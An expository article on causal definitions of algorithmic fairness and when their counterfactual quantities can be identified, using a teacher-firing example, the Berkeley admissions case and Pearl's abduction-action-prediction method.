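# Identifying the counterfactual quantities used in causal definitions of fairness

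## Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A causal definition of fairness compares a decision with the one the same person would have received if a protected attribute, such as sex or race, had been different. An employer's files may record that a woman was rejected, but not what the decision would have been had she been a man. Statisticians call this unrecorded outcome a counterfactual. Identification is the part of causal inference that establishes when data, together with assumptions about what causes what, are enough to calculate it. Much of the mathematics comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his co-workers, who from the 1990s on expressed causal questions with equations and graphs. Machine learning researchers adopted these methods in the 2010s, when automated systems had begun to inform hiring, lending and criminal-risk assessment.

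Causal inference is the study of what interventions do, and it requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in their review, *Causal Inference*. A small example shows what can go wrong without these assumptions.

### Equal firing rates in a biased system

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, imagine an automated system that decides at the end of the school year which teachers to fire. C is the location of the school, with C = 1 for a high-income area and C = 0 for a low-income one. A is the average level of the teacher's class at the start of the year, high or low. Y is the decision, with Y = 1 for firing. Location affects both firing and class level, because pupils in high-income areas tend to arrive better prepared. Class level may also affect firing, in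 which case the system punishes teachers for having weak classes.

Class level therefore has the same role here that sex or race has in other cases. It is a convenient substitute because a head teacher could reassign classes, while nobody can reassign an applicant's sex.

Half the schools are in high-income areas. There, 80 percent of classes start at a high level; in low-income areas, 20 percent do. For a district of 1,000 teachers the probabilities in the example translate into these numbers:

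| Area | Class level | Teachers | Firings | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income (C = 1) | high | 400 | 27 | 0.0675 |
| High-income (C = 1) | low | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Low-income (C = 0) | high | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Low-income (C = 0) | low | 400 | 4 | 0.01 |

The figures look fair when totaled by class level. Of the 500 teachers with high-level classes, 29 lose their jobs, and so do 29 of the 500 with low-level classes, a rate of 0.058 in both groups.

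The firing rates for high-level and low-level classes are equal only by coincidence. Teachers in high-income areas have a much greater risk of being fired overall (52 firings against 6), and most of them teach high-level classes. This raises the firing rate for high-level classes by enough to cancel the penalty for teaching a low-level one.

To separate the two influences, we can suppose that every teacher in the district is given a low-level class, while the schools stay where they are and the firing system stays the same. The 500 teachers in high-income areas would then be fired at a rate of 0.25 and the 500 in low-income areas at a rate of 0.01, for a total of 130 firings and an overall rate of 0.13. If every teacher had a high-level class instead, the two rates would be 0.0675 and 0.02 and the overall rate about 0.044, so having a low-level class roughly triples the average risk of being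 fired.

Makhlouf and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that any fairness measure relying solely on correlation will fail to detect such a bias. The table already contains the contrast between 0.25 and 0.0675, and an analyst who compared teachers within each area would find it without any causal vocabulary. But correlation gives no reason to split the data by area rather than by some other column. It also gives no rule for combining the two comparisons, which point in opposite directions here because teachers with low-level classes are slightly safer in low-income areas.

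### Equations, graphs and worlds

The thought experiment of reassigning every class needs a precise meaning, and a structural causal model provides one. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use, such a model has four parts:

- a set U of background variables, whose values come from outside the model and which nobody observes;
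- a set V of observed variables;
- a function for each observed variable, giving its value from other observed variables and from some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables.

The teacher example comes with probabilities only, but it is easy to write equations that reproduce them. One choice among many is:

- C = U_C, where U_C is 1 or 0 with equal probability;
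- A = high if U_A is at most 0.8 (when C = 1) or at most 0.2 (when C = 0), and A = low otherwise;
- Y = 1 if U_Y is at most the firing rate in the table for that combination of A and C, and Y = 0 otherwise.

U_A and U_Y are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all three background variables are independent. These three are the only source of randomness in the model. Once their values are fixed, the equations determine everything else, so all differences between teachers come from them. U_Y, for instance, represents the factors other than area and class level that affect the chance of dismissal, such as absences or a quarrel with the head, and a teacher with a low U_Y is more vulnerable to dismissal.

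Nobody knows such equations for a real institution. A causal graph requires less, because it specifies only which variables enter each equation, not the form of the equations. An arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects, which gives C → A, C → Y and A → Y. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one. For example, the absence of an arrow from A to C means that changing a teacher's class would not move her school to another neighbourhood.

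Some variables also share a cause that nobody recorded, which is called hidden confounding. Suppose influential parents steer strong pupils into certain classes and also protect the teachers of those classes from dismissal. This background variable then enters the equations for both A and Y, and the graph gains a two-headed arrow, A ↔ Y. A model is Markovian, and so has no hidden confounding, if it is acyclic, meaning that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself, and its background variables are independent and each affect only one observed variable. An acyclic model in which some observed variables share an unobserved cause is semi-Markovian. The equations above are Markovian, but adding the influential parents would make them semi-Markovian.

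An intervention, written do(A = low), replaces the equation for A with the constant "low" and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows into A. The definition assumes that one mechanism can change without disturbing the others, a property that Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, call modularity. This assumption might fail in a real district. If the administrators adjusted the firing system after hearing that every class was now weak, the old firing rates could not be used to predict the result.

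The counterfactual variable Y_low is the value Y would take for the same individual if an intervention set A to low. A teacher with U_C = 1, U_A = 0.5 and U_Y = 0.1 works in a high-income area. Her U_A is below 0.8, so she has a high-level class, and her U_Y is above 0.0675, so she keeps her job. If A is set to low and her background variables stay the same, the threshold for U_Y rises to 0.25. Her U_Y is now below the threshold, so she loses her job. For this teacher, Y_high = 0 and Y_low = 1.

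The calculation involves two worlds, the actual one and the one under do(A = low). They are versions of the same teacher's life because they share the same background variables. If she also happened to be absent more often in the second world, we could not learn the effect of her class by comparing the two.

In *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, Correa and Bareinboim (2024) use these definitions to derive consistency, a rule that connects counterfactual variables to data. Under this rule, Y_a equals the observed Y for anyone whose A was in fact a. The teacher above had a high-level class, so her Y_high is her observed outcome. Every personnel file therefore contains only one of the two values, Y_high or Y_low.

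### Observing, intervening and asking a counterfactual

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. For the teachers they are:

| Level | Notation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | P(Y = 1 \| A = low) | How often do teachers with low-level classes lose their jobs? | 0.058 |
| Intervening | P(Y = 1 \| do(A = low)), or P(Y_low = 1) | How often would teachers lose their jobs if every class were low-level? | 0.13 |
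| Asking a counterfactual | P(Y_high = 0 \| A = low, Y = 1) | Of the teachers who had low-level classes and lost their jobs, what share would have kept them with high-level classes? | depends on the equations |

A question about an intervention concerns only the world after the change. The counterfactual in the last row combines two worlds, one in which these teachers had low-level classes and lost their jobs, and one in which the same teachers had high-level classes. Questions about discrimination against a particular person tend to have this form because they start from what happened to that person.

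Answers at the three levels can differ widely. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a medical model in which a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mostly to resistant patients, guided by a symptom that only those patients show. In the records, 74 percent of patients who take the drug survive, against 32 percent of those who do not. However, the survival rate would be 25 percent if everybody took the drug and 40 percent if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2 percent would have survived with the drug.

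The same work contains a general result, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which shows that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level. Here "almost never" means that the probability of an exception is zero for a model picked at random from all possible models, under any smooth distribution. The theorem is about data alone, but a causal graph adds assumptions from outside the data, and with these, data from one level can determine some answers at a higher level.

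Experiments can also estimate some third-level (counterfactual) quantities, contrary to what researchers long assumed. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, build on a procedure for this called counterfactual randomisation. In the teacher example, the school would record which class it was about to give each teacher and then assign one at random. It could then estimate P(Y_low = 1 | A = high) from the teachers who were about to get high-level classes but received low-level ones. But no experiment can estimate the probability that a teacher would lose her job with a low-level class and keep it with a high-level one, because that requires observing both outcomes for the same person.

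### Blocking paths and adjusting for a confounder

The figure of 0.13 came from comparing teachers within areas and then averaging over areas. To know when such a procedure is legitimate, one has to work out from a graph which variables carry information about which others. The standard tool is d-separation. It deals with paths, a path being any sequence of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. As Shpitser and Pearl define it, a set of variables Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

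- the path contains a chain (→ M →) or a fork (← M →) whose middle variable M is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, a variable where two arrowheads meet (→ M ←), and neither the collider nor anything downstream of it is in Z.

A two-headed arrow counts as having an arrowhead at each end. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in any model with that graph.

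For a small case, suppose the firing system ignored class level, so that A had no arrow to Y. Suppose also that the district reviewed a teacher's file whenever she had a low-level class or lost her job. With R for the review, the graph is

A ← C → Y and A → R ← Y

Two paths connect A and Y. One passes through the fork at C, which makes A and Y associated in the raw data, and the collider R blocks the other. Holding C fixed blocks the first path too, so under this graph firing rates within each area should be the same for both class levels. The actual rates in high-income areas are 0.0675 and 0.25, which rules the graph out.

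Looking only at reviewed files would be a mistake, because review is a collider and conditioning on it opens the path between class level and firing. Any reviewed teacher with a high-level class must have been fired, since nothing else would have triggered the review. Class level and firing would therefore be strongly associated among the reviewed files, even in a district where neither influenced the other.

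The same reasoning tells an analyst what to adjust for. A back-door path from A to Y is one that begins with an arrow into A, like A ← C → Y in the original example. It carries association that has nothing to do with the effect of A. By the back-door criterion, a set of measured variables suffices for adjustment if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that A affects. With C as that set, the adjustment formula is

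P(Y = 1 | do(A = a)) = Σ_c P(Y = 1 | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c)

The formula follows from the structure of the model. Without hidden confounding, the joint distribution of the three variables is a product with one factor per equation:

P(c, a, y) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(y | a, c)

Setting A by intervention replaces the equation for A, so the factor P(a | c) drops out and the other two stay. Summing over the values of C gives the formula.

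The plain conditional rate is almost the same expression, with P(C = c | A = a) in place of P(C = c). Only the weights differ. Of the teachers with low-level classes, 20 percent work in high-income areas, so the observed rate is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.058. In the district as a whole 50 percent do, and the rate under intervention is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.13. (Makhlouf and colleagues print P(A = a | C = c) as the weight for the observed rate. It gives the right number here only because both variables split evenly.)

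This also works with more than three variables. In a Markovian model, the effect of every intervention is identifiable from observational data, meaning that it is the same in all models with the given graph and data. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by deleting factors in the same way, and show that adjusting for all the variables the intervention does not affect is always enough to identify the effect.

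In practice, each value of the attribute must also occur in each group. If high-income areas had no low-level classes, there would be no data to estimate the rate of 0.25, and the formula could not be applied. Even with the existing data, most of the 0.13 depends on the 100 teachers in that cell of the table, and in a district of 50 teachers the cell would contain five.

### When the confounder is hidden

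All this depends on having C in the dataset. In *Identifiability of Causal-based Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2022) use the same example but leave the neighbourhood unrecorded. They give two models that produce nearly the same observed data but have firing rates of 0.135 and 0.125 under do(A = low). The share of teachers who have a high-level class and lose their job is 0.079 in one model and 0.0798 in the other, so one could tell the models apart with enough data.

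Without the column for area, the original table shows 29 firings among 500 teachers with high-level classes and 29 among 500 with low-level ones. The original model fits these data, with intervention rates of 0.044 and 0.13. So does a model in which the system fires 5.8 percent of teachers by lottery, where both rates are 0.058. Both models are also compatible with the graph A → Y, A ↔ Y, because an arrow in a causal graph permits an effect without requiring one. Even unlimited data of this kind would therefore not be enough to determine whether the district penalises weak classes.

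An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how observational data can fail to determine the effect of an intervention. In it, a variable X copies a hidden variable. A second variable Y depends on X, and also on whether X and the hidden variable differ. Without intervention they never differ, so this second influence does not affect the observed data. Setting X to 1 by intervention makes them differ in half the population. Under this intervention, the probability that Y = 1 is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in another, even though the two models generate identical observational data.

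Hidden confounding does not always have this result. Much depends on which variables it ties together, and c-components keep track of that. A c-component is a maximal set of variables linked to one another by chains of two-headed arrows. Suppose class level affects firing only through M, the improvement in test scores that the system credits to the teacher, while the unrecorded neighbourhood affects both class level and firing:

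A → M → Y and A ↔ Y

The c-components are {A, Y} and {M}. If another variable shared an unobserved cause only with Y, it would join A and Y in their component, because a c-component contains all variables connected by a chain of shared unobserved causes.

A useful rule in the 2020 survey by Makhlouf and colleagues is that the effect of A is identifiable whenever no chain of two-headed arrows connects A to a variable it directly affects. Here A directly affects only M, which is in a different component, so the effect is identifiable although the neighbourhood is missing from the data. One estimates the effect of A on M, which has no confounding, then the effect of M on Y while adjusting for A, and combines the two:

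P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) × Σ_a′ P(y | m, a′) × P(a′)

This is the front-door formula. It requires strong assumptions, including that the neighbourhood influences test-score improvement only through class level. That seems doubtful in a real district, where private tutoring can also affect improvement.

The graph A → Y, A ↔ Y has no intermediate variable that could help identify the effect of A on Y. A shares a component with Y, the only variable it affects, and Shpitser and Pearl prove that the effect is not identifiable. They call this the bow arc graph, after its shape, and it is the simplest graph in which identification fails. For larger semi-Markovian graphs, they give an algorithm that returns either a formula for the effect of an intervention or the part of the graph that makes such a formula impossible.

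## How fairness definitions become counterfactual probabilities

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union distinguishes disparate treatment, where a protected attribute enters the decision, from disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that one way to prove disparate treatment is to show that a "similarly situated person" outside the protected class would not have had the same adverse outcome.

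This legal test is already a counterfactual. A plaintiff may look for a real colleague who resembles her in everything except the attribute. Causal definitions replace that colleague with the plaintiff herself in a world where her attribute is different. This comparison is ambiguous, because if a woman had been a man, her degree subject or work history might have been different too. The similarly situated person could be a man with her actual CV, or the man she would have been, with whatever CV he would have had. Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with the man who has her CV. Other definitions use the man she would have been, and much of the disagreement between formulas comes from this choice.

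Disparate impact also involves causation. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2015 US Supreme Court decision that requires plaintiffs to show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity. An employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and judging that defence requires knowing how much of the disparity comes from the job-related requirement.

Researchers in machine learning turned to counterfactuals because observed rates could not show which mechanism had produced a gap between groups. The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 34 percent of female applicants. Makhlouf and colleagues report that the rates within departments were about the same. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Demographic parity requires that all groups receive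 favourable decisions at equal rates. The admission rates violate it by ten points, and they would violate it by the same amount if the university had produced the gap by marking women down.

In the formulas below, a and a′ are two values of the attribute, X is everything else on a person's record, and Y = 1 is the decision at issue, such as a dismissal or refusal.

### Effects on everybody and on one group

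The total effect compares two interventions on the whole population:

P(Y_a′ = 1) − P(Y_a = 1)

This quantity is how much more often the decision would occur if everybody had a′ than if everybody had a. For the teachers, with a′ = low and a = high, it is 0.13 − 0.044, or about 0.086.

A total effect of zero does not rule out discrimination. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* that half the population could be strongly discriminated against while the other half was favoured just as strongly.

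The effect can also be defined only for people who have a particular attribute, A = a. P(Y_a′ = 1 | A = a) is the probability that they would receive the decision if they had the other attribute, a′. The difference between this probability and their actual rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the effect on that group, which statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated.

Of the teachers with low-level classes, 20 percent work in high-income areas. With high-level classes, they would lose their jobs at a rate of 0.0675 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.0295. Their actual rate is 0.058, so their weak classes cost the 500 of them about 14 jobs. Teachers with high-level classes have much more to lose from a change. With low-level classes their rate would rise from 0.058 to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.202, which means 72 more dismissals. Most of them work in high-income areas, where the penalty for a weak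 class is severe. (The calculation uses rates within each area because, in this model, two teachers in the same area do not differ systematically in their background variables just because their classes differ.)

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, which takes account of everything on a person's record. A decision is counterfactually fair if, for every record x and every pair of attribute values,

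P(Y_a = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y_a′ = 1 | X = x, A = a)

Counterfactual fairness requires that, given all we know about a person, the chance of the decision would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. Kusner and colleagues write the original formula with a predictor Ŷ instead of Y to distinguish the prediction from the actual outcome, such as default on a loan, which past prejudice may have influenced.

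The teachers' records contain only the area. For a teacher in a high-income area with a high-level class, the two sides are 0.0675 and 0.25. In a low-income area, they are 0.02 and 0.01. The firing system therefore fails in both areas, but in opposite directions.

This criterion compares the same person under different values of the attribute, so it allows different predictions for two people with identical records. Suppose a test adds one point to the scores of one group, so that X = A + U, where A is 0 or 1 and U is ability. If two applicants both score 5, the one with A = 0 has an ability of 5 and the one with A = 1 has an ability of 4, so a predictor based on ability alone will rate them differently. The predictor is still counterfactually fair, because changing either applicant's attribute would change the score but not the ability. In the formula, x is the person's record in the actual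 world, and that record may be different in the counterfactual world.

Kusner and colleagues call this an individual-level definition, but it still averages over people with the same recorded attributes. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) places it between a stronger requirement, that each individual's decision be the same under both values of the attribute, and a weaker one, that the total effect be zero. If two teachers have the same record, and one would lose her job only with a weak class and the other only with a strong one, the probability of dismissal given that record is the same for either kind of class, even though the class decides the outcome for both teachers. Kusner and colleagues considered the stronger requirement, that Y_a and Y_a′ be equal with probability 1, but preferred their own, partly because it is unclear whether a lottery drawn separately in each world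 would be unfair.

### Splitting the effect by path

Counterfactual fairness treats every influence of the attribute as objectionable. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argues that this is too restrictive for a case like Berkeley, where sex might affect admission both directly and through the choice of department. One may accept the path through department choice and still forbid the university to treat a man and a woman differently if they submit the same application.

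Separating the paths requires a counterfactual in which the attribute has one value for one purpose and another value for the rest. Let M be a mediator, a variable through which A affects Y, such as the department. Y_{a′, M_a} is the decision with the attribute set to a′ and the mediator set to the value it would have had under a. This is a nested counterfactual, since one counterfactual variable appears inside another. Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects both use it:

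- Natural direct effect: P(Y_{a′, M_a} = 1) − P(Y_a = 1)
- Natural indirect effect: P(Y_{a, M_a′} = 1) − P(Y_a = 1)

With a = female and a′ = male, the direct effect is the change in the admission rate if the university treated all applicants as men but they applied to the departments they would have chosen as women. The indirect effect is the change if the university treated them all as women but they applied to the departments they would have chosen as men. A simpler alternative is the controlled direct effect, which is the change when all applicants are assigned to the same department and only their sex changes. It avoids nested counterfactuals, but it has a separate value for each department.

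Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, adapted these measures to one group at a time and added a third for influences that do not start from the attribute at all:

- Counterfactual direct effect: P(Y_{a′, M_a} = 1 | A = a) − P(Y_a = 1 | A = a)
- Counterfactual indirect effect: P(Y_{a, M_a′} = 1 | A = a) − P(Y_a = 1 | A = a)
- Counterfactual spurious effect: P(Y_a = 1 | A = a′) − P(Y_a = 1 | A = a)

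The direct and indirect effects mean the same as before, but only for people who actually have attribute a. The spurious effect compares two groups after giving both the same attribute. Any remaining difference comes from back-door paths, like the one through the school's location. If all teachers had high-level classes, those who now have low-level classes would lose their jobs at a rate of 0.0295 and the others at a rate of 0.058, so the spurious effect is −0.0285.

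Chiappa's own criterion combines the path-by-path approach with the personal record. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same with her attribute changed along the unfair paths only. In the Berkeley case, where only the direct path is unfair, this means

P(Y_{a′, M_a} = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y_a = 1 | X = x, A = a)

for a woman whose record x contains her qualifications and her department. More complicated cases have unfair paths through other variables. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, sex affects both education, which the employer may legitimately consider, and hobbies, which serve as a proxy for sex. An applicant would then keep her actual education and receive the hobbies she would have had as a man.

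### Whether the attribute was necessary

None of these definitions takes the decision itself as evidence. A rejected applicant's complaint begins with it, and the matching formula is the probability of necessity:

P(Y_a′ = 0 | A = a, Y = 1)

One fairness definition uses the share of refused people with attribute a who would have been accepted with a′. Kusner and colleagues discuss a version that also conditions on X, and they call it the probability of sufficiency. In Pearl's terminology it is the probability of necessity, because it concerns whether the refusal would have happened without the attribute.

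We can learn something about a person from the decision made about them. In the earlier equations for the teachers, a teacher with a low-level class in a high-income area loses her job if her U_Y is at most 0.25, so her dismissal narrows down her U_Y. If it is 0.1, she would have kept her job with a high-level class, because the threshold would have been 0.0675. If it is 0.05, she would have lost her job with either class.

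### What makes a definition hard to compute

The table gives the counterfactual term in each definition. Each world is counted once, and the actual world is included if the expression uses observed facts about people.

| Definition | Counterfactual term | Worlds | Conditions on consequences of the attribute? | Nested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | P(Y_a′ = 1) | 1 | no | no |
| Effect on one group | P(Y_a′ = 1 \| A = a) | 2 | no | no |
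| Counterfactual fairness | P(Y_a′ = 1 \| X = x, A = a) | 2 | yes, if X contains any | no |
| Natural direct effect | P(Y_{a′, M_a} = 1) | 2 | no | yes |
| Natural indirect effect | P(Y_{a, M_a′} = 1) | 2 | no | yes |
| Counterfactual direct effect | P(Y_{a′, M_a} = 1 \| A = a) | 2 | no | yes |
| Counterfactual indirect effect | P(Y_{a, M_a′} = 1 \| A = a) | 3 | no | yes |
| Counterfactual spurious effect | P(Y_a = 1 \| A = a′) | 2 | no | no |
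| Path-specific counterfactual fairness | P(Y_{a′, M_a} = 1 \| X = x, A = a), in the simplest case | 2 or more | yes | yes |
| Probability of necessity | P(Y_a′ = 0 \| A = a, Y = 1) | 2 | yes, on the decision | no |

How hard a quantity is to identify depends largely on the last three columns. An expression with a single world describes the result of an intervention, which an experiment could estimate if somebody could assign the attribute. With two or more worlds, the analyst has to know how the same background variables behave in each. This can still be easy, as with the effect on one group, which involves two worlds but for the teachers required only weighting the observed rates differently.

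Conditioning on a consequence of the attribute is much harder than conditioning on the area, which stays the same whatever class a teacher has. Suppose a teacher's record also contains the improvement in test scores that the system credits to her, and that this figure depends on the level of her class. A low figure is evidence about her background variables, such as her skill, but the figure would have been different with another class. The analyst must therefore first use the figure to learn about her background variables, and then work out what it would have been with the other class.

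Nested counterfactuals are also difficult because they combine conditions that nobody ever observes together. For a woman who applied to Berkeley, the files contain the department she chose as a woman but not the decision she would have received there as a man. The indirect effect depends on the department she would have chosen as a man, which the files don't contain either. *Fair Enough?* (2023) states that the finer-grained a measure is, the more likely it is that observational data alone are not enough to compute it. Whether a particular quantity can be computed from the data depends on the causal graph.

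### Designing a predictor and auditing one

A designer can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the predictor's inputs so that no counterfactual probabilities have to be estimated. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of the attribute A, which are variables that A does not affect directly or indirectly. Intervening on A leaves these variables unchanged, so any function of them is unchanged too.

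The designer also does not need the whole causal graph. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) consider cases where data and background knowledge fix the direction of only some arrows in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*. They give an algorithm that sorts variables into definite descendants of the sensitive attribute, definite non-descendants and undecided ones. If the attribute has no causes in the graph, variable selection works as well as it would with the full graph. The method assumes no hidden confounding.

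In practice, race and sex may affect every available predictor, leaving none to select. Kusner and colleagues judged that this was so when they tried to predict first-year grades for 21,790 American law students from their earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They estimated background variables instead. One model inferred a student's general knowledge, and another used the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. Their typical prediction errors were 0.929 and 0.918, against 0.873 for a model that used all the data, so they were modestly less accurate. The fairness guarantee also now depends on the assumed equations, because if the estimate of "knowledge" still contains some effect of race, the prediction will too.

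Leaving the attribute out does not achieve the same thing, as another of their examples illustrates. An insurer uses preference for red cars, X, to predict accidents, which depend only on aggressive driving, U. Members of one racial group like red cars more but drive no more aggressively. In a linear model where A is race, X = αA + βU and the accident rate is γU. Predicting from X alone penalises the group for liking red cars. Regression on both X and A gives (γ/β)(X − αA), which equals γU, so including race makes the predictor fair. A fair predictor can therefore use a descendant of the attribute, provided that the attribute's influence cancels out.

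An auditor has to take the predictor as it is. Suppose the district publishes its code, and the rule is to fire any teacher whose credited improvement is below 3 points. One teacher had a low-level class and a credited improvement of 2. The auditor can run the code on any input, but to tell whether her class level affected the decision, they also need to know what her credited improvement would have been with a high-level class. That depends on how pupils learn and how she teaches, which the code does not describe.

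An auditor with access to the code can see whether the attribute is an input. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* notes that the absence of a direct effect cannot be confirmed from outside. But investigators can usually see only a system's outputs, not its workings, according to Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*.

An audit can be made easier by conditioning on fewer facts about the person. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, a study of how to distribute public resources such as school funding, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) find that conditioning on descendants of the attribute generally requires knowing all the structural equations. An auditor who conditions only on non-descendants needs just the equation for the outcome, provided they can deal with confounding. For the teacher above, the audit would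 then cover everyone in her area with a low-level class and ignore her own credited improvement.

The probability of necessity makes sense only in an audit. It uses the decision as evidence about the person, and a designer who has not yet built the predictor has no decision to use. Kusner and colleagues therefore reject it as a design criterion but accept it as a way to assess existing practice.

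### When the definitions disagree

The firing system satisfies demographic parity, with a dismissal rate of 0.058 for both class levels, but violates counterfactual fairness. The opposite would be true if the district ignored class level and chose teachers by lottery, with the same number of dismissals in each area as before (52 in high-income areas and 6 in low-income ones). Changing a teacher's class would then have no effect on her chances of dismissal, so the total effect would be zero and the system would be counterfactually fair. But about 43 of the 500 teachers with high-level classes would lose their jobs, compared with 15 of the others. This disparity would be entirely spurious, arising only because most high-level classes are in the areas with more dismissals.

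This example bears on a dispute over whether the two criteria differ. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. The first claim holds if the attribute and the decision share no causes. Averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over all records gives P(Y_a = 1 | A = a) = P(Y_a′ = 1 | A = a), and without shared causes the right-hand side equals the observed rate for the other group, P(Y = 1 | A = a′). In the lottery, the school's location is a shared cause, which is why the lottery can satisfy counterfactual fairness without satisfying demographic parity. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* (2024), notes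 that the original paper by Kusner and colleagues had an appendix on the relation between the two criteria.

Zhang and Bareinboim derive what they call the causal explanation formula, which splits an observed disparity into its components. Without a mediator, it amounts to adding and subtracting one counterfactual term. For the original firing system:

P(Y = 1 | low) − P(Y = 1 | high) = [P(Y = 1 | low) − P(Y_high = 1 | low)] + [P(Y_high = 1 | low) − P(Y = 1 | high)]

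The first bracket is the effect of class level on teachers with low-level classes, 0.058 − 0.0295 = 0.0285. The second is the spurious effect, −0.0285, and they sum to a disparity of zero. With a mediator, the same method splits the first bracket into a direct and an indirect part. The values depend on the starting group. If we start from teachers with high-level classes, the same disparity of zero consists of 0.144 and −0.144.

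Direct and indirect effects can also hide each other. In one simulation by Zhang and Bareinboim, the observed disparity was 0.009. Changing the attribute lowered the probability of the outcome by about 0.81 on the direct path alone and by about 0.80 on the indirect path alone, but changing it on both made almost no difference. An employer who hired only people whose religion matched that of their neighbourhood would produce this pattern if people lived among others of their faith. This employer would pass a test of the total effect despite using religion in every decision.

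In one example of a purely spurious disparity, a company hires on education alone, in a society where educated people are less religious. A rejected applicant sues, and the court finds from data on earlier cases that the company hires non-believers and rejects believers. The disparity is −1, and the direct and indirect effects are zero. Taken literally, a disparity of −1 means that no applicant was an educated believer. A court therefore could not have learned from the records that both effects are zero, because this requires knowing the hiring rule.

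Researchers disagree about whether a spurious effect means the company has discriminated. Zhang and Bareinboim count spurious effects as indirect discrimination. They have redlining in mind, in which banks deny services to areas whose residents differ in race from those elsewhere. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, causal definitions permit back-door paths because these are not effects of race. Kusner and colleagues take a position in between. They think one should also protect a cause of the protected attribute if it seems an unfair basis for a decision, as a mother's race would.

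## Computing a counterfactual by abduction, action and prediction

An analyst who has a complete structural causal model, with all its equations and the distribution of its background variables, can compute any of these fairness measures by a single method. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl published it in 1994, and it appears as Theorem 7.1.7 in Pearl's book *Causality* (2000). Let e be what the analyst knows about a person, such as the contents of a personnel file. To find out what the decision would have been if the attribute had been a′, the analyst takes three steps:

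1. Abduction: update the probabilities of the background variables from P(u) to P(u | e), to take account of the file.
2. Action: replace the equation for the attribute with A = a′ and leave all the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: compute the decision from the new set of equations, using the updated probabilities.

In logic, abduction is reasoning from an observation back to what would explain it. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives the example of a driver who takes a city street instead of the freeway and needs an hour to get home. Such a slow trip suggests that traffic was unusually heavy that day, so the driver's estimate of how long the freeway would have taken may be quite different from the estimate made before setting out.

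As a formula, the three steps are

P(Y_a′ = y | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) × 1[Y_a′(u) = y]

Y_a′(u) is the decision that the new equations produce when the background variables have the values u. The bracket is 1 if that decision is y and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total updated probability of the background values that would lead to y.

Once u is fixed, the equations determine everything else, so P(u | e) is P(u) / P(e) if u reproduces the file e, and zero otherwise. The counterfactual probability is the total probability of all u that both reproduce the file and lead to y when the attribute is changed, divided by P(e). Balke and Pearl (2013) write it in this form in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a reissue of a 1994 conference paper. A computer can approximate it by generating a million imaginary people from P(u), discarding everyone whose file differs from e, changing the attribute of the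 rest and finding the share whose decision is then y.

A nested counterfactual such as Y_{a′, M_a} needs one more calculation in the prediction step. For each u, the analyst first computes the value the mediator M would have if the attribute were a, then inserts that value into the equation for Y with the attribute set to a′.

Makhlouf and colleagues note that the theorem covers both Markovian and semi-Markovian models, provided that the analyst knows P(u). With a complete model, the analyst can compute any counterfactual even when there is hidden confounding, although the confounding does change the answers.

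### A linear example

Suppose the district rates its teachers instead of firing them. A is 1 for a high-level class and 0 for a low-level one, X is the class's average score in the tests at the end of the year, and Y is the teacher's rating. The equations are

X = 60 + 10A + U_X

Y = 0.5X + 4A + U_Y

U_X and U_Y average zero and are independent of how the district assigns classes. U_X covers other influences on the test scores, such as the teacher's skill, and U_Y covers other influences on the rating, such as the head's opinion of her lessons. Having a high-level class raises the rating by 5 points through the test scores (half of 10) and by another 4 directly.

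One teacher's low-level class averaged 62, and she received a rating of 30. Abduction gives U_X = 62 − 60 = 2 and U_Y = 30 − 31 = −1. The action step sets A to 1. The prediction step then gives a counterfactual class average of 60 + 10 + 2 = 72 and a counterfactual rating of 36 + 4 − 1 = 39.

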